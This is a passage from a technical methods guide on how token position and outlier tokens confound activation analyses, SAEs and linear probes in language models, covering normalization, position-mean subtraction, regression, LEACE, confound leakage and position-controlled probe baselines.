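Outliers can distort even this scalar. If one token in 128 has length 3,000 and the others have length 100, the root mean square is 283 and the average is 123. Dividing by the root mean square would give ordinary tokens a length of 0.35 instead of 1, so it is best to exclude outliers before calculating the scalar.

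To give every token the same length, a researcher has to divide each activation by its own norm:

$$x' = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

Rescaling activations to the same length removes a position-dependent norm, which greatly reduces the effect of outliers on the variance. If the first activation in each 128-token text is at right angles to the others, and the others have no common direction, the outlier direction holds about 1/128 of the variance (0.8%) after rescaling, however long the first activation was. A model's final normalization has a similar effect. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance is 64% just before it and 6% just after.

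Rescaling does not change the direction of the outliers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues showed that normalization turns outlier tokens into nearly identical vectors with a few large coordinates. A probe can still recognise these tokens, and a clustering algorithm may still put them in their own cluster.

Rescaling activations to unit norm can even create a position-dependent direction, as the model's own normalization can. If activations share a common component and the rest of their content shrinks with position, rescaling makes the common component longer at later positions. The mean activation then differs between positions even if it was the same before.

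Researchers often subtract the average activation first:

$$x' = \frac{x-\mu}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert}$$

This also gives every token's activation vector length 1. Centring removes whatever all tokens share, which makes the differences between their directions clearer. It doesn't remove a direction that changes with position, because it subtracts the same $\mu$ from every token.

"Centring" can also mean subtracting the average of a single token's own coordinates, as LayerNorm does. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses this version:

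$$x' = \frac{x - m\mathbf{1}}{s+\epsilon}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of $x$, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Every rescaled activation has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. *ScopeSAE* needs this rescaling because it trains one SAE on activations from several layers, whose sizes can differ greatly. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 use a similar method. Subtracting $m$ removes only the component along the all-ones vector, which has no particular connection with position, so position-dependent directions remain.

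### Standardizing and whitening

Standardizing treats each coordinate $k$ separately, using its mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over all tokens:

$$x'_k = \frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) standardizes its SAE inputs with statistics from 50,000 activations. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1, so two coordinates with massive activations can no longer account for most of the total variance.

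Those coordinates still mark the outlier tokens, however. Suppose that one token in $T$ has the value $M$ in some coordinate and the others have values near 0. The standard deviation is about $M/\sqrt{T}$, and the outlier's standardized value is

$$\frac{M - M/T}{M\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{T}\right)}} = \sqrt{T-1}$$

If each 128-token text has one outlier of size $M$, the outlier's standardized value is about 11, regardless of how large $M$ is. If $M$ is 3,000 and the ordinary values have a standard deviation of 1, standardizing shrinks their standard deviation to about 0.004. The coordinate then shows almost nothing except whether a token is an outlier. Excluding the outliers before calculating the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ prevents this.

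Standardizing doesn't remove a gradual change in norm, because it applies the same operation at every position. It doesn't remove a position-dependent direction either.

Fixed operations like this can be built into the SAE's weights after training, so the finished SAE accepts raw activations. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) does this with the mean and standard deviation, and the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams do it with their scalars. This isn't possible with unit norm, because the divisor is different for every token. Anyone using an SAE trained that way has to rescale each input and then undo the rescaling on the output. *Training SAEs*, a guide to the SAELens software library, lists the normalization method as a setting, and researchers should report which one they used.

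A more thorough method calculates the mean and standard deviation separately at each position $t$:

$$x'_{t,k} = \frac{x_{t,k}-\mu_{t,k}}{\sigma_{t,k}}$$

This removes the average effect of position on direction and size, coordinate by coordinate. It does not remove position-dependent correlations between coordinates, or effects of position that differ between kinds of text.

The method fails at a BOS token. Its activation is the same in every text, so $\sigma_{t,k}$ is 0 and the formula divides by zero. In practice, rounding errors may make the standard deviation slightly larger than 0, and the division then scales those errors up to the size of ordinary values.

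Outliers at varying positions also distort the rescaling. In the earlier example, where one text in a hundred has the value 1,000 at position 7, the standard deviation there is about 100. Dividing by it makes the ordinary tokens at position 7 about a hundred times smaller than those at a position without outliers. The method also needs plenty of data. With 128 positions and 4,096 coordinates, it estimates over a million means and standard deviations in total, and with 100 texts each standard deviation has a typical error of about 7%.

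Whitening standardizes principal components instead of coordinates. In Delisle and Tan's version, the columns of $V$ are the principal components and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$:

$$x' = (x-\mu)\,V\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_i+\epsilon}}\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}\lambda_1$$

Without $\epsilon$, whitening would give every component the same variance, so PC1 couldn't dominate. But whitening applies the same transformation at every position, and it removes neither a gradual change in norm nor a position-dependent direction. It can make a gradual effect more prominent by scaling up low-variance directions, which may contain much of the position information.

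| Method | What it removes |
|---|---|
| One global scalar | neither norm nor direction |
| Unit norm, with or without centring | norm |
| Standardizing within each token | norm |
| Standardizing each coordinate | neither, but it shrinks massive activations |
| Standardizing by position | the average effect on both |
| Whitening | neither, but it shrinks PC1 |

Rescaling by a global scalar, standardizing coordinates and whitening can't remove the position information available to a linear probe. All three are reversible linear operations, apart from a constant shift, so adjusting the probe's weights can give exactly the same predictions as before. If training penalizes large weights, rescaling changes which directions the probe relies on, but the position information is still there.

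### Comparing the methods on SAEs

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with several of these methods on four models, using three random seeds each, and reversed the preprocessing before scoring the results. The table gives the content FVU on all tokens (lower is better). They didn't report unit norm for Qwen or Gemma.

| Preprocessing | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
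| Standard (centring only) | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| Centring and unit norm | 0.138 | 0.222 | – | – |
| Standardizing within each token | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |

Rescaling made almost no difference in three of the models. In Qwen, standardizing within each token raised the content error by nearly half, probably because this method gives every token the same weight during training. A small relative error on an outlier then counts for little, but it becomes large when the researcher restores the original length.

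Whitening lowered Qwen's content error by 39% but raised its total FVU to 2.4 times the standard value. The choice of $\epsilon$ probably explains both changes. PC1 holds so much of Qwen's variance that $\epsilon$ is hundreds of times larger than the average variance of the other components. Most of those components therefore grow by about the same factor, while PC1's size relative to them falls to about a hundredth of what it was. This trains the SAE more to reconstruct the content and less to reconstruct PC1. PC1 bypass, which removes PC1 before the SAE and adds it back afterwards, gave a similar content FVU of 0.202.

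Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs without the outliers, dropping activations whose length after centring was more than ten times the median. The next table compares the total FVU of these SAEs with that of the standard SAEs, on all tokens and on ordinary tokens (those below the cutoff).

| Model | Standard, all tokens | Trained without outliers, all tokens | Standard, ordinary tokens | Trained without outliers, ordinary tokens |
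|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.004 | 3.53 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.009 | 0.080 | 0.129 | 0.128 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.0004 | 0.315 | 0.014 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044 | 6.44 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

An SAE that always output the average activation would have an FVU of 1, so the scores of 3.53 and 6.44 are worse than that. Nearly all of this error comes from the few tokens missing from the training data. Given an activation far longer than any in its training data, the SAE can output an equally long vector in the wrong direction. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma SAEs did slightly better than the standard ones. For unclear reasons, the Qwen SAE did worse, with a content FVU of 0.343 compared with 0.278 for the standard SAE.

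Errors on outliers matter when a researcher inserts the SAE's output back into the model. In GPT-2, using the SAE trained without outliers raised the loss from 4.11 to 5.32, which more than triples perplexity. To guard against this, researchers can leave the activations of excluded tokens unchanged and apply the SAE only to the rest.

Released dictionaries can fail in the same way. One of the Qwen Scope SAEs for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, but 0.24 when the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms are excluded. A researcher who evaluates this SAE without the filter would wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

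These comparisons used only 64 passages, with about 4,600 ordinary tokens per model. They also measure reconstruction, not whether position confounds the results, so a low FVU is no evidence that an SAE's latents are free of positional information.

### Which method to use

The table gives reasonable starting points. PCA should be refitted after any exclusion, especially in Pythia and Qwen2.5, because the evidence that a length cutoff removes PC1's dominance comes from Qwen3-8B.

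| Model or purpose | Choice |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with BOS | Keep BOS in the input and drop its row |
| GPT-2 without BOS | Drop position 0 |
| Gemma 2 with BOS | Find BOS by its token number and drop its row |
| Pythia, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, or Llama 3.1 without BOS | Drop tokens by length, checking the cutoff at each layer |
| Clustering or PCA | Drop outliers and recalculate the mean; use unit norm if length doesn't matter |
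| Linear probe | Apply the same exclusions in training and use; standardize with training data only |
| Training an SAE | Drop outliers, then use one global scalar; leave dropped tokens unchanged in the running model |
| Using a released SAE | Copy its BOS setting, exclusions and scaling |
| Studying attention sinks | Keep all tokens and use at most a global scalar |

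## Subtracting position by averaging or regression

After dropping the outliers from the table, researchers can remove the gradual effect of position by subtracting position means, using regression, or erasing the directions that predict position.

### Three procedures

The simplest procedure averages the activations at each position and subtracts the average:

$$\tilde h_{c,t} = h_{c,t} - m_t, \qquad m_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} h_{c,t}$$

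Here $h_{c,t}$ is the activation at position $t$ of text $c$, and $m_t$ is the position mean over $C$ texts. Subtracting $m_t$ from $h_{c,t}$ leaves the context component and the residual in Song and Zhong's four-part decomposition. The cleaned activations at each position average exactly zero over the texts used to estimate $m_t$, so they have zero covariance with every function of position, such as the index, its logarithm or an indicator for the second half of the text.

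Regression replaces the separate averages with a few functions $f_j$ of position. For each coordinate $k$, the researcher fits

$$h_{c,t,k} = a_k + \sum_{j=1}^{J} b_{jk}\,f_j(t) + e_{c,t,k}$$

by least squares and keeps the residual $e_{c,t,k}$. Common choices for the functions are:

- linear: $t$
- logarithmic: $\log(t+1)$, which changes fastest at the start of a text
- spline: cubic polynomials over successive ranges of positions, joined smoothly
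- sinusoidal: $\cos(\pi s(t+\tfrac12)/T)$ for $s = 1, \dots, K$, where $T$ is the length of the texts.

The residual has zero covariance with the functions of position chosen for the regression, but not necessarily with other functions of position. If the true effect of position is logarithmic and the texts are long, a straight line explains only 75% of the effect's variance, and a probe can still use the remaining 25%.

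The third procedure is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It finds the directions in the activations that covary with position and removes them:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

The matrix $W$ whitens the activations, which gives all directions the same variance. $P$ then projects onto the whitened directions that covary with the position variables $Z$, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. Subtracting the result from the activations removes their covariance with $Z$, and changes them less in mean squared distance than any other formula of the form $Ax+b$ that removes it.

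Belrose and colleagues prove that, when $Z$ marks class membership, no linear predictor of $Z$ can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. The result holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used to train most probes. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss within a class is at least its loss at the class mean. Replacing every activation with the shared mean therefore can't increase the expected loss, and it makes the prediction constant. If $Z$ contains numerical functions of position instead of classes, the guarantee covers only squared error.

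Subtracting each position's mean activation also makes the mean the same at every position, so it gives the same guarantee as LEACE on the fitted data. It changes the activations less than LEACE because it uses each token's known position. Suppose the activations have a single coordinate and position explains 5% of its variance. Subtracting the means removes that 5%, while LEACE has to remove the whole coordinate.

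| Procedure | Needs the token's position when applied | Guarantee on the fitted data |
|---|---|---|
| Position means | yes | equal means at all positions |
| Regression | yes | zero covariance with the chosen functions |
| LEACE, one class per position | no | equal means at all positions |
| LEACE, a few functions of position | no | zero covariance with those functions |

LEACE with one class per position can remove too much information from activations in long texts. With $T$ positions, it removes up to $T-1$ directions, and noise in the estimated means is enough to make it remove that many. GPT-2 accepts 1,024 tokens, but its activations have only 768 coordinates, so LEACE could replace every activation with the overall average. Replacing the classes with ten functions of position limits the loss to ten directions.

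### What remains

None of these procedures removes differences in spread between positions. Suppose a coordinate is 1 or -1 with equal probability on early tokens, and 3 or -3 with equal probability on late ones. Its mean is 0 in both cases, so subtraction changes nothing. But its square is 1 on early tokens and 9 on late ones, so a nonlinear probe can learn to tell them apart. Standardizing each coordinate by position would remove this difference, but not differences in the correlations between coordinates.

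In trained models, position affects more than the mean activation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2024) found that SAEs reconstruct later tokens less accurately, and suggested that activations there contain more features. Subtracting a mean wouldn't reduce the number of features.

Even a linear score can retain information about position, because equal means don't rule out a useful ranking under AUROC (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). For example, suppose a coordinate is always 0 for early tokens, while for late tokens it is -1 three quarters of the time and 3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, yet ranking tokens from low to high gives an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting late ones. If the groups are the same size, a cutoff at -0.5 classifies 87.5% of tokens correctly. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy would give this coordinate a weight of zero, but another method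 of choosing the cutoff could find the difference.

Differences in the position effect between kinds of text, such as prose and code, also remain unless the researcher subtracts separate means for each kind.

Earlier methods tried to remove nonlinear traces of a concept by protecting against one type of nonlinear predictor, but the protection didn't carry over well to other types. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against all nonlinear predictors without destroying other information is intractable unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

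### When the label also depends on position

Removing position only from the activations makes a concept's effect look too small if the concept is more common at some positions than at others. Suppose half the tokens are early and half are late, and the concept is present in 20% of the early tokens and 80% of the late ones. Without the concept, a coordinate averages 0 on early tokens and 4 on late ones. The concept adds 1 to the coordinate at either position.

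| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Activation | Activation minus position mean | Label minus position mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, concept absent | 40% | 0 | -0.2 | -0.2 |
| Early, concept present | 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late, concept absent | 10% | 4 | -0.8 | -0.8 |
| Late, concept present | 40% | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Tokens with the concept average 4.2 and those without it average 0.8. The concept contributes 1 of the 3.4 difference, and position contributes the other 2.4.

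The position means are 0.2 for early tokens and 4.8 for late ones. After subtraction, tokens with the concept average 0.32 and those without it average -0.32. The difference of 0.64 is too small. The concept is more common late in the text, which is part of the reason the late mean is higher, so subtracting the position means also removes part of the concept's effect.

Subtracting the label's position means as well solves the problem. If the label is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, its position means are 0.2 and 0.8. In the last two columns of the table, the remaining activation equals the remaining label in every row, so regressing one on the other gives a slope of 1, the correct effect.

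This is an instance of the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem from econometrics. In the least-squares regression

$$a = \beta y + \gamma^{\top}z + \varepsilon$$

let $a$ be one coordinate of the activation, $y$ the label and $z$ a set of functions of position, including a constant. The theorem states that the estimate of $\beta$ is the same as the slope from regressing the residual of $a$ on the residual of $y$, where both residuals come from regressions on $z$:

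$$\hat\beta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tilde y, \tilde a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)}$$

Using the original label with the cleaned activation gives a smaller slope:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,\tilde a)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = \hat\beta\,(1-R^2_y)$$

where $R^2_y$ is the share of the label's variance that position explains. In the example this is 36%, which gives 0.64. Cleaning only the activations therefore doesn't create an effect where there is none, at least in this linear setting, but it shrinks real ones. Cleaning only the label gives the correct slope too, because what remains of the label has no covariance with the part of the activation that position explains.

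The theorem holds even if the concept's effect varies by position, but the estimate is then a weighted average of the effects at each position. With separate position means, each position's weight is proportional to its number of tokens times $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of tokens there with the concept. A position where every token has the same label gets no weight. If the concept were absent from all early tokens and present in all late ones, the cleaned label would be zero everywhere, and no regression could separate the concept from position.

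The theorem also applies to a least-squares probe, which predicts the label from all the coordinates at once. Training the probe on cleaned labels and cleaned activations gives the activations the same weights as training it on the original data with the functions of position as extra inputs. This equivalence doesn't hold exactly for logistic regression or for probes that penalize large weights. Cleaned labels are also no longer all 0 or 1, so a standard classifier can't use them.

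Adding position to the probe's inputs controls for position in the probe's weights but not in its accuracy. Snoek and colleagues warn against this approach in brain imaging, because the combined model's accuracy includes whatever the confound predicts by itself.

LEACE behaves like subtraction here if other coordinates also encode position. If the example had a second coordinate that was 1 on late tokens and 0 on early ones, LEACE would keep the first coordinate minus 4.6 times the second. This equals the first coordinate minus its position mean, apart from a constant, so the difference between the classes would again be 0.64. With only the first coordinate, LEACE would delete the concept along with position.

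Position also remains detectable within each class. Among tokens with the concept, the cleaned activation is 0.8 early and 0.2 late. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that, in general, LEACE's guarantee covers the data as a whole, not each task label separately. The paper also discusses SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. This helps keep a classifier accurate, but SPLINCE is a poor choice for testing a position confound because the covariance it preserves includes the part due to position.

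### How many texts to average

If a coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$ at a given position, its average over $C$ independent texts has an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(m_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{C}$$

With $C$ texts, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{C}$. That is $0.1\sigma$ for 100 texts, about $0.013\sigma$ for the 6,400 that Song and Zhong used, and about $0.006\sigma$ for the 32,000 samples that Dong and colleagues averaged.

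This error matters because it is the same for every new token at a given position, so a probe can use it. Suppose position explains 2% of the variance. With 100 texts, subtraction removes the true effect but leaves an error worth about 1% of the variance, so it only halves the problem. With fewer than about 50 texts, it makes the problem worse. In general, the number of texts needs to be well above $1/R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of variance that position explains.

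Late positions often have much less data. If 1,000 texts reach position 50 but only 10 reach position 500, the typical errors in the position means are $0.03\sigma$ and $0.32\sigma$. If only one text reaches a position, its activation equals the position mean, and subtraction turns it into a row of zeros. If two texts do, subtraction makes their activations negatives of each other. It is better to drop such positions or group them into wider ranges.

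Means at late positions can also reflect differences between long and short documents. A regression with a separate constant for each text addresses this by estimating the position effect from changes within texts. The researcher then subtracts only the fitted position effect and leaves the constants in the activations.

Smoothing reduces the error in the estimated mean at each position by also using data from neighbouring positions. Fitting ten functions of position instead of 500 separate means reduces the number of parameters about 50-fold, so the average error variance can be up to 50 times smaller. The actual gain is smaller because neighbouring tokens in the same text are not independent.

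Whether smoothing is safe depends on the shape of the position effect. Song and Zhong found that in GPT-2, the three lowest frequencies account for 95.4% of the matrix of similarities between position means, and the five lowest for 98.2%, so a few cosines capture most of the curve. The ten lowest frequencies account for 95.6% in BLOOM on random tokens, but only 70.2% in BERT on code. Position effects tend to change fastest near the start, where a smooth curve fits worst. A reasonable compromise is to use separate means for the first 25 or so positions and a spline in $\log(t+1)$ after that. Plotting the average residual from this fit at each position shows whether any position effect remains.

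Beyond the fitted range, there is no position mean to subtract, and regression has to extrapolate. A cubic polynomial can quickly reach unrealistic values, while the cosines above repeat in reverse order, giving position $T$ the same correction as position $T-1$ and position $2T-1$ the same as position 0. LEACE can still be applied because it doesn't use the token's position, but new positions may shift activations in directions that it hasn't removed. Position means can change abruptly beyond a model's training length, so it is safest to collect texts that cover the positions in the analysis.

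### Fitting on training texts only

Estimating the position effect from all the texts before splitting them into training and test sets can bias a probe's accuracy downwards. The evidence comes from brain imaging, where Snoek and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict gender from the brain scans of 217 people. The confound was brain size, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with gender.

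They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset first, performance fell significantly below chance in all the white matter analyses and some of the grey matter ones. When they instead fitted the regression on the training part of each fold and applied it to both the training and test parts, performance was lower than without correction but stayed above chance.

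To show why, the team simulated random features with no relation to the target, so the correct accuracy was 50%. Regressing out the confound on the whole dataset pushed accuracy below 50%, especially with many features and a strong confound. With 1,000 features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%. Regressing out the confound within folds kept accuracy at about 50% throughout.

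In that extreme case, regression on the whole dataset makes each feature's overall correlation with the target exactly zero. If a feature correlates positively with the target in the training set, it must correlate negatively in the test set. The classifier learns the training-set relationship, so it makes the wrong predictions on the test set. In the published version, Snoek and colleagues conclude that, of the methods they tested, only regression within folds seems to control for confounds properly.

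The same mechanism applies to activations, which have thousands of coordinates, but the size of the bias in a typical probe study is unknown. It should be largest when there are few texts and the labels closely follow position. Researchers can avoid it with little extra work by splitting the data by text, estimating the position means, regression or LEACE from the training texts, and applying the result unchanged to the test texts. *Family lexicon*, a study that uses language models to predict brain activity, follows this procedure to remove the effect of the length of people's names.

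### When removing a confound adds information

Linear confound regression can cause another problem for nonlinear probes, even when it is fitted only on training data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed in *Confound-leakage* that it can add information about the confound to the features in a form that nonlinear models can use. They fitted every regression within folds.

The main test used the prediction target itself as the confound. Removing it by regression should make prediction harder, and it did for logistic regression. But across ten public datasets, performance rose on eight for decision trees, on seven for random forests and small neural networks, and on five for support vector machines with a nonlinear kernel. In one example using bank customer data, a decision tree's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98, although the features before and after regression had a median correlation of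 0.99.

An improvement could mean that the regression removed noise and revealed a real signal. To check, the team shuffled each feature, which destroys any real signal, and then ran the regression. In the bank data, the AUROC on the shuffled features was 0.48 before the regression and 0.99 after it, so the information must have come from the regression.

Subtracting group means can reveal which group an example came from when a feature has few distinct values. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other. Subtracting the group means gives -0.50 and 0.50 in the first group, and -0.51 and 0.49 in the second. A decision tree can identify the group from these tiny differences, which weren't there before. Skewed features can also leak information. In a simulation with 100 random features, the R² after regression was 0.23 for skewed features and -0.04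 for normally distributed ones.

The problem also appeared in clinical data. The team used 6,016 speech features from 126 people to predict attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Removing age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC of a random forest from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing only the depression score raised it to 0.91, and doing so with shuffled features still gave 0.84. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from leaked information about depression, which is correlated with ADHD.

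*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* attributes a similar but small improvement to leakage. Its evidence is weaker because removing confounds can also legitimately improve predictions.

These experiments didn't use language models, but some language-model data have the same properties. An SAE latent is exactly zero on most tokens. If its mean is 0.020 at position 10 and 0.023 at position 11, subtraction turns those zeros into -0.020 and -0.023, so each value identifies a position. Ordinary activations are less prone to this because they vary continuously, although rounding in a 16-bit format could have a similar effect. An outlier left in the data shifts the ordinary tokens at its position by a larger amount.

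Linear probes are much safer, as Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage in linear models. For a nonlinear probe, the researcher can adapt a shuffling test to position by shuffling activations among texts at the same position, subtracting the position effect and training the probe on the original labels. Shuffling removes the concept but keeps position, so a score above what chance would give without position information shows that the probe can still use position. If the score is higher than it was before subtraction, the procedure has leaked information. Shuffling within positions matters because, in one of the team's simulations, shuffling a feature across all the data showed no leakage, while shuffling it within the groups defined by the confound did.

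### Tests on language models

The closest tests of LEACE on language models removed gender or part of speech rather than position. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasure had a less lasting effect on gender bias in those profession predictions. The difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their true profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when the team trained a new classifier on the erased data. One likely reason is that gender differences remained within professions, which the global guarantee doesn't cover. A probe trained after LEACE might recover part of a position effect in the same way.

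The team also erased part of speech from the input to every layer of seven Llama and Pythia models, using about four million tokens to fit the procedure. In Llama 7B, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised it to 3.24. Much of that increase therefore had nothing to do with part of speech. A researcher who erases position at several layers of a running model should refit the procedure layer by layer, as the team did, because each edit changes the next layer's input.

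Dong and colleagues removed position means in the attention blocks of a small rotary model. Removing the means for tokens 4 to 256 raised perplexity only slightly, from 6.06 to 6.24, while removing those for the first four tokens doubled it to 12.28. When they removed only the difference between each of those four means and the overall average, perplexity rose above 1,000. Whether the overall average is added back makes no difference to a probe on saved activations, because the probe's offset absorbs it, but it can be critical in a running model.

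These experiments show that the methods work as designed and measure how much damage the methods can do. They don't test whether subtracting position makes a probe's results on natural text more trustworthy.

### Properties that vary with position

A position mean contains everything that differs on average between positions, including real differences in the text. Suppose 90% of the emails in a dataset start with a greeting. The mean activation at the opening positions then includes 90% of the greeting's effect. Subtracting this mean leaves 10% of the effect in emails with a greeting and −90% in emails without one. Clustering might then single out the emails without a greeting, although nothing in their original activations represents its absence.

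Researchers can separate document structure from the token's index by estimating the position means from passages that start at random points in longer documents. Greetings, titles and conclusions can then occur at any index, so their effects largely average out. The passages should otherwise resemble the data being analyzed, since the position effect can differ between kinds of text. Subtracting these means leaves the effect of a greeting intact, which is suitable when greetings are part of what is being studied. If greetings are a confound, researchers can add a variable for the part of the document to the regression.

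Sentence structure is related to a token's index only near the start of the text. The token at position 2 is almost always near the beginning of a sentence, while the one at position 200 could be anywhere in one. Subtracting the mean activation at each position therefore removes the average effect of opening a sentence from the first few tokens, but leaves nearly all of it later in the text. Texts with longer sentences also reach their second sentence at a higher index. If sentence structure could explain the labels, the regression needs separate terms for position within the sentence, sentence number and sentence length.

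Token frequency behaves similarly. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier dimensions, which have unusually large values on many tokens, to a tendency to favour frequent tokens. If common words make up 40% of tokens at one position and 50% at another, subtracting each position's mean removes the effect of that gap, but not the difference between common and rare words at the same position. Adding log token frequency to the regression also removes its linear effect.

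Subtracting position has little effect on properties that are almost independent of it. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) compared the activations of pairs of words in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B and found that the first principal component of the differences mainly tracked the difference in length between the words' last tokens. A researcher studying relations in meaning would have to remove the effect of word length separately.

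## Training and testing probes

Removing the average effect of position from activations doesn't stop a probe from using position, because the spread of activations still differs between positions and the effect of position can vary between kinds of text. Researchers therefore need to check the probe itself, whether or not they have cleaned the activations.

### How position gets into a probe

A label correlates with token position most directly when it tends to occur early or late in a text, like confidence in the earlier example. Differences in text length can also create this correlation, even if every token in a text has the same label. If the positive texts have 100 tokens each and the negative ones have 50, every token after position 50 is positive.

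Many probes read only the last token of each text. In a text of $T$ tokens, that token is at position $T-1$, so these probes read texts of different lengths at different positions. False statements might be longer than true ones just because many of them contain the word "not". Linear regression can often estimate a token's position to within about 25%, so a probe could easily distinguish a 20-token statement from a 40-token one.

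Other probes use mean pooling, which averages the activations over the whole text. This is risky if the average includes an outlier token. Suppose the first token has the value 3,000 in some coordinate, while the other tokens have values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average in that coordinate is then about $3000/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

| Tokens in the text | Average with the first token | Average without it |
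|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 0 |
| 24 | 125 | 0 |
| 25 | 120 | 0 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 |

The ordinary tokens change these averages by only about 0.2, so the pooled value is enough to determine a text's exact length. If the positive texts have 20 to 24 tokens and the negative texts have 25 to 30, a cutoff of 122 separates them perfectly, regardless of their meaning. Dropping the outlier before averaging removes this signal, but a weaker one remains because the average for a longer text includes more late positions.

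Existing probes differ in which tokens they use. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026), Marks and Tegmark's truth probes read the final input token, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes average a score over all the tokens in a response. If scores tend to rise over the course of a response, averaging gives longer responses higher scores.

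### Comparing the probe with position alone

Every probe result should come with the score of a position-only baseline on the same test data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive token scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose 80% of positive tokens and 20% of negative ones are in the second half of their texts. A baseline that gives late tokens a score of 1 and early tokens a score of 0 has an AUROC of

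$$0.8\times 0.8+\tfrac12\,(0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.8)=0.80$$

In the example with 100-token and 50-token texts, the rule "positive after the first 50 tokens" has an AUROC of 0.75. Finer position bins might improve the baseline in the first example but not in this one, because the first 50 positions are equally common in both classes.

If a probe scores 0.82 and the position-only baseline scores 0.80, the comparison doesn't show whether the probe uses position. The probe might rely almost entirely on position, or it might ignore position and detect the concept fairly well.

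Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a better comparison. They train one probe on the baseline information $B$ alone and another on $B$ together with the activation $h$, then take the difference in performance:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h])-\mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

The zero replaces the missing activation. To control for position, $B$ could contain an indicator for each position bin. The subtraction removes what position alone predicts, avoiding the inflated accuracy that Snoek and colleagues warned about.

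This differs from subtracting the baseline's score. For example, suppose half the tokens are early and half are late, and the concept is present in 20% of the early tokens and 80% of the late ones. Suppose also that one coordinate of the activation is 1 for early tokens with the concept, -1 for late tokens without it, and 0 for all others. This coordinate marks only the exceptions to the rule that late tokens have the concept and early tokens don't.

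| Input to the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position | 80% |
| Activation | 60% |
| Position and activation | 100% |

In conditional probing, adding the activation to position raises the score by 20 points, because the activation supplies the information that position lacks. A probe on the activation alone scores 20 points lower than a probe on position alone, so comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that the activation is useless.

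Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to control for word identity rather than position. They studied ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer, and measured how much information about part of speech each of its two contextual layers adds to what the word itself provides. The added information fell from 0.20 bits in the lower layer to 0.16 in the upper one when measured by simple subtraction, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 with conditional probing. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word already provided.

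### Matching positions across classes

Matching removes the relationship between label and position from the data. If the example has 1,000 tokens, the counts are as follows.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 400 |
| Late | 400 | 100 |

Keeping 100 tokens from each cell makes position useless as a predictor, at least at this level of detail, but it discards 600 tokens. Reweighting keeps all 1,000 tokens and gives those in the small cells a weight of 2.5 and those in the large cells 0.625, so each cell has a total weight of 250. The uneven weights make estimates noisier, roughly as if the dataset had 640 equally weighted tokens, but this is still more than the 400 left after discarding.

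The researcher should match or reweight the test data as well as the training data. Narrower bins control position more closely but leave fewer tokens in each cell. If a bin contains only one class, the researcher has to drop it or merge it with another, because no weighting can balance it.

A probe may do worse after matching simply because it has less training data. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) controlled for this in *Fresh in Memory* by also training probes on random subsets of the same size as the matched data. To test whether a model's activations encode when it learned something, they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in successive stages on facts about invented names, then trained probes to tell which stage a name came from.

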